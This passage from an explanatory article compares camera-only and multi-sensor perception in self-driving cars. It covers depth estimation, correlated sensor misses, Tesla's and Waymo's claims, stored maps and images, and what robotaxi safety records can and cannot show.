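If the car is travelling at 20 metres a second and the vehicle ahead at 10, the vehicle appears twice as far away as it is. An oncoming vehicle travelling at 20 appears at half its true distance. If a pedestrian is walking towards the spot the car is about to reach, and both keep a steady speed and direction, the pedestrian stays at the same place in the image. There is then no drift, so the formula puts the pedestrian infinitely far away.

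Software can detect that pedestrian by their growing size in the image. If an object's image grows from 36 to 45 pixels wide in half a second, and the closing speed stays constant, the car will reach the object in 36 × 0.5 / 9 = 2 seconds. This works for moving objects of unknown size. It doesn't give the distance, since 2 seconds could mean 40 metres at 20 metres a second or 10 metres at 5 metres a second.

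A stationary car can't estimate depth from its own motion. When it stops at a junction, it can still use the distances to kerbs and walls that it measured on the way there, but it has no earlier measurement for a van that has just come round the corner.

A second camera solves all three problems. With two cameras 1.2 metres apart behind the windscreen, the position of an object 50 metres away differs by 24 pixels between the two images, and a half-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about a metre. The cameras take both images at the same moment, so it doesn't matter whether the car or the object is moving. Memory can therefore replace the second camera when the car is moving past stationary objects, but it works much less well otherwise.

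Depth from motion also needs visible texture, since software can't match points on a blank wall from one image to the next. It needs accurate motion sensors too, because an unmeasured turn of 0.05 degrees between images shifts everything by almost a pixel, more than the error assumed in the table.

Besides drift, neural networks can learn how large cars usually are and use the point where the wheels meet the road. They can therefore do better than these calculations suggest, but how much better has to be measured.

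### Tesla's comparison with radar

Tesla announced in May 2021 that it would remove radar from the Model 3 and Model Y cars it built in the US. Experts quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* saw fundamental hurdles to relying on cameras alone.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave two technical reasons. One, reported by Teslarati, was that cameras deliver several orders of magnitude more bits per second than radar or lidar. Each Tesla camera at the time produced roughly 530 million bits a second, from about 36 images a second of 1,280 by 960 pixels, with 12 bits per pixel. But an image washed out by the sun has as many bits as a clear one, so the bit rate is a poor measure of what a camera can detect in bad conditions.

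According to Teslarati, Musk's other reason was that "radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio). That can happen when a filter gives the radar too much weight, for instance if the radar reports a bridge overhead as an obstacle. Musk's statement is plausible for Tesla's radar and software in 2021, but it gives no reason to think that a better radar with accurate error estimates would add nothing.

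At Tesla's AI Day that year, Andrej Karpathy showed a clip from the project to remove radar. It plotted an object's distance and speed as measured by radar, by a network that processed single images, and by the video network, which stored past features. The video network's speed estimates were "basically right on top of the radar signal", and its distance estimates were also much better than the single-image network's.

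The clip is evidence that memory can replace one of radar's functions, but the evidence is limited. As with its other clips, Tesla gave no error figures, so we can't tell how often the match was that close. The single-image network was also a weak baseline for speed. It couldn't estimate speed, so Tesla calculated it from changes in the network's distance estimates, which magnifies any errors in them. Above all, the clip shows the cameras and radar both working, but removing radar matters most when the cameras aren't working.

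Tesla was initially cautious on the road. It limited Autosteer, its lane-keeping feature, to 75 mph on cars without radar until May 2022, Electrek reported. Lifting the limit shows that Tesla had become more confident in its cameras, but not what measurements it relied on.

### Misses that two sensors share

If dust hides a pedestrian from the camera from the start, the scene model has nothing to remember, and looking again through the same dust adds little. A different kind of sensor helps to the extent that it fails at different times:

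chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses when the first has

Suppose two sensors each miss 1% of hazards. The result depends almost entirely on how often the same cause defeats both.

| Share of the first sensor's misses that also defeat the second | Hazards both miss | Out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% | 10 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
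| 50% | 0.5% | 500 |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 |

If half the misses are shared, the pair misses 50 times as many hazards as two independent sensors would. Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore badly overestimate the car's safety.

A less accurate sensor can therefore be the better addition. A radar that misses 10% of hazards, independently of the camera, lowers the joint miss rate from 1% to 0.1%. A second camera that misses only 1%, but shares half of its misses with the first, lowers it to 0.5%. Another image from the same camera a moment later is often close to the bottom row, because a camera that misses a hazard in one frame tends to miss it in the next.

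A second sensor also adds false alarms, because the car must react when either sensor reports something to benefit from having both. If each sensor raises a false alarm in 1% of cases, independently, the pair raises one in about 2%. Tracking doubtful objects early makes these false alarms less disruptive, as it does with ghost objects.

In a talk reported in Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, described a dust storm in Phoenix in which a Waymo car's lidar identified a pedestrian when its cameras could barely see anything. He accepts that people drive with eyes alone and that cameras could "approximately match" them, as quoted in TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*. But he thinks a driverless car should be much safer than a person, and that with weak sensors the improvement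 in safety "flattens out way too early".

Suppose the software misses 1% of the hazards that the cameras register, and the cameras fail to register another 0.1%. The system then misses about 1.1% of hazards. Making the software ten times better reduces this to 0.2%, and another tenfold improvement reduces it to 0.11%. Further software improvements make almost no difference, because the cameras still miss 0.1%.

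The central question in the dispute is whether real cameras have such a floor at a level that matters, and evidence from one dust storm can't settle it. A camera-only car can also slow down or stop when it can't see, losing time rather than safety. To do that, it has to recognise that its view is poor, and in the crashes NHTSA is investigating, Tesla's software often failed to do so in time.

### What Waymo and Tesla say now

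Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) says that cameras "aren't enough" for driverless operation at scale and that a car also needs lidar and radar. Dolgov added that the sensors are more than backups for each other, and that data from each is processed separately before the software combines the results. Separate processing should make it less likely that one software fault disables all three.

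Tesla disagrees. Ashok Elluswamy, its vice-president of AI, said in February 2026 that self-driving "is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem" and that the cameras already capture enough information, according to Tesla North's *Tesla AI Chief* (2026). On an earnings call in July, he dismissed the "so-called experts" who say a car needs lidar, radar and high-definition maps, and said Tesla's robotaxis had shown that safe autonomy was possible "with just cameras", according to a transcript from Tesla (2026).

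Elluswamy and Dolgov could both be right about the information cameras provide, which may be enough in nearly all driving but too little in the rare conditions that determine how safe a driverless car can become.

Both companies have money at stake. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports 9.7 million cars delivered and 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions. Subscriptions had risen to 1.74 million by the end of September, according to 苏's report on Tesla's third-quarter results, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (2026). If driverless operation turned out to need lidar, Tesla could not make the cars it has already delivered driverless through a software update. Its training data also comes from the cameras on customers' cars.

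Waymo has designed its own lidar, radar and chips, and runs a robotaxi service that competes with Tesla's. If cameras were enough, rivals could copy the service with cheaper cars. Both companies' statements have some value as evidence, because each company knows its own system better than outsiders do, but each also has reason to publish the examples that suit it.

Historically, most engineers have sided with Waymo. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes a consensus of almost two decades, which Tesla broke with in 2016, that a driverless car needs different types of sensors to cover each other's weaknesses.

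### Maps from earlier drives

A stored map is also persistent state, though other cars may have gathered the data for it. Waymo describes its maps as another input, like a sensor, but one "acting as a mental memory".

A map reduces the work sensors must do on an unchanged road. A car that knows where a traffic light hangs has to search only a small part of each image for it, much as Dickmanns's cars searched for edges where they expected them. The map also provides lane positions when snow or a lorry hides the paint. Waymo says its maps help most in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and leave the onboard computer more capacity to process whatever is moving or new.

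Mapping a new city with human-driven cars can take months, and the maps then need continuous updates, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm. To use a map, the car must also know its own position accurately. Tesla says its software works without these maps.

When the road has changed, the car needs sensor evidence strong enough to override its map. Suppose a mapped lane is closed on one day in a thousand, and a camera reports a barrier 95% of the time when one is present and 1% of the time when none is. After one report, the probability that the lane is closed is only 9%. A second report raises it to 90% if the two are independent, which they aren't if the camera repeats the same mistake. A car that relies on its map therefore needs more evidence to detect roadworks than a car without one. Maps lower the demands on sensors only where they are correct, and the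 car needs good sensors to check that.

Stored photographs could do some of a map's work without anyone having to label lanes. In 2026, Jia, Zhang and colleagues, in *Spatial Retrieval Augmented Autonomous Driving*, added images from Google Maps to the nuScenes drives. For each of the car's cameras, their software:

1. looks up the nearest stored street image
2. reprojects it to match the camera's direction
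3. computes a reliability score between 0 and 1, from the distance to the place where the photograph was taken and its similarity to the current view
4. adds information from the stored image to the network's top-down grid, multiplied by that score.

They added this to existing networks for several tasks:

| Task | Network | Without stored images | With stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping lanes, road edges and crossings (precision) | MapTRv2 | 61.5% | 73.4% |
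| Labelling occupied space (overlap) | FB-OCC | 39.1% | 39.7% |
| Detecting objects (precision) | BEVFormer | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| Planning, all drives (collision rate) | VAD | 0.37% | 0.36% |
| Planning, night drives (collision rate) | VAD | 0.55% | 0.48% |

The stored images help a great deal with the road but not with the vehicles and people on it, as we would expect from photographs of empty streets. FB-OCC gained 0.6 points from stored images, whereas ST-Occ, which uses a memory of the last few seconds, scored 3.0 points above FB-OCC. The improvement at night is encouraging but small, and the collision rate for plans three seconds ahead didn't change.

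Stored images can also be wrong. About 5% to 7% of the nuScenes frames had a misaligned image, such as one from a road underneath the overpass the car was on. The researchers found these by hand and left them out of the main dataset. They then tested MapTRv2 with half of the images missing or replaced by random ones. It scored 69.3% with the reliability score, 65.4% without it, and 61.5% with no stored images.

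Random images are an easy case, however, because they look nothing like the current view. A photograph of the same street taken before workers repainted the lanes would look very similar, so the reliability score would probably be high and the network would add the old lanes to its map. The test doesn't measure this error, which is the one a car most needs to avoid.

### Which sensors the cars carry

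Waymo has cut its sensors sharply between generations, which could look like support for Tesla's argument. Electrek gives the numbers for both Waymo generations:

| Car | Cameras | Lidars | Radars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, fifth generation | 29 | 5 | 6 | 40 |
| Waymo, sixth generation | 13 | 4 | 6 | 23 |
| Tesla, as Karpathy described it in 2021 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Tesla has since removed the ultrasonic sensors too. Zoox uses cameras, lidar and radar, like Waymo, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

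Almost all of Waymo's reduction is in cameras. Waymo (2026) attributes it to a new 17-megapixel camera, which lets the car see in every direction with fewer cameras than it would need at 5 or 8 megapixels. The new camera has about twice as many pixels as an 8-megapixel one, so it can cover about twice the area in the same detail. Waymo also moved more processing onto its own chips, and says cheaper lidar and radar components helped lower the cost.

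None of these reasons involves memory. Waymo replaced many sensors with fewer, better ones but kept cameras, lidar and radar. In an earlier announcement, Waymo (2024) said the new set still has overlapping fields of view all round the car, up to 500 metres away, and called redundancy essential. Short-range lidars also measure distances to within centimetres when people walk close to the car or someone opens a car door.

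Memory may have made it easier for Waymo to remove some of its cameras. A scene model is well suited to tracking a vehicle through a narrow gap between two cameras' views, as Dickmanns found when he used memory in place of sideways-facing cameras. But Waymo hasn't said that memory helped, and its use of fewer cameras is evidence about camera resolution rather than memory.

### What safety records can show

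In July 2026, Elluswamy called Tesla's robotaxi record a "huge validation" of using only cameras. The cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised in six cities in Texas and Florida, with "zero notable incidents". He said all reported incidents involved others hitting stationary Tesla cars.

That distance is too short to show much. A robotaxi that caused one notable incident every 500,000 miles on average would still have a 47% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one. The total had reached nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, according to 苏's report. The same robotaxi would have only a 2% chance of driving that far without a notable incident, so a full account of those miles would be much more informative, provided it included a definition of "notable".

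Carscoops reports that Waymo has driven 220 million miles without a human driver. That is enough to measure common types of crash well, but not to compare death rates precisely. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and Musk put annual road deaths at 30,000 to 40,000, which is one every 75 to 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect only two or three deaths over Waymo's total mileage.

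Larger numbers wouldn't isolate the effect of the sensors either, because Waymo and Tesla cars also differ in software, maps, training data, cities and the weather they drive in. BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) noted in July that Tesla's service had spread from Austin to only a few other cities, all in Texas and Florida. Miles under human supervision are no substitute for driverless miles, because the driver may prevent the crashes that would reveal a sensor's weakness. Lambert's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo calls the attempt to develop driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit".

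Fleet records can more easily show that a sensor is unnecessary than that it is needed. If camera-only cars drove hundreds of millions of miles in all weathers with very few serious crashes, that would show that lidar and radar aren't necessary. If they crashed often, the cause might be the cameras or the software. Waymo's good record can't show that its lidar is needed, because Waymo has no driverless fleet without lidar to compare it with.

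A direct test would be to record drives with all the sensors, then train and run the same software with some of them withheld. In a simulated version of this test, adding radar or lidar to TransFuser v6's cameras raised its driving score by about three points. But TransFuser v6 has no listed memory, so the result doesn't show whether a persistent scene model would have closed the gap. To find out, researchers would have to compare four versions of one system: cameras alone and cameras with lidar, each with and without memory, on drives that include glare, dust and hidden pedestrians.
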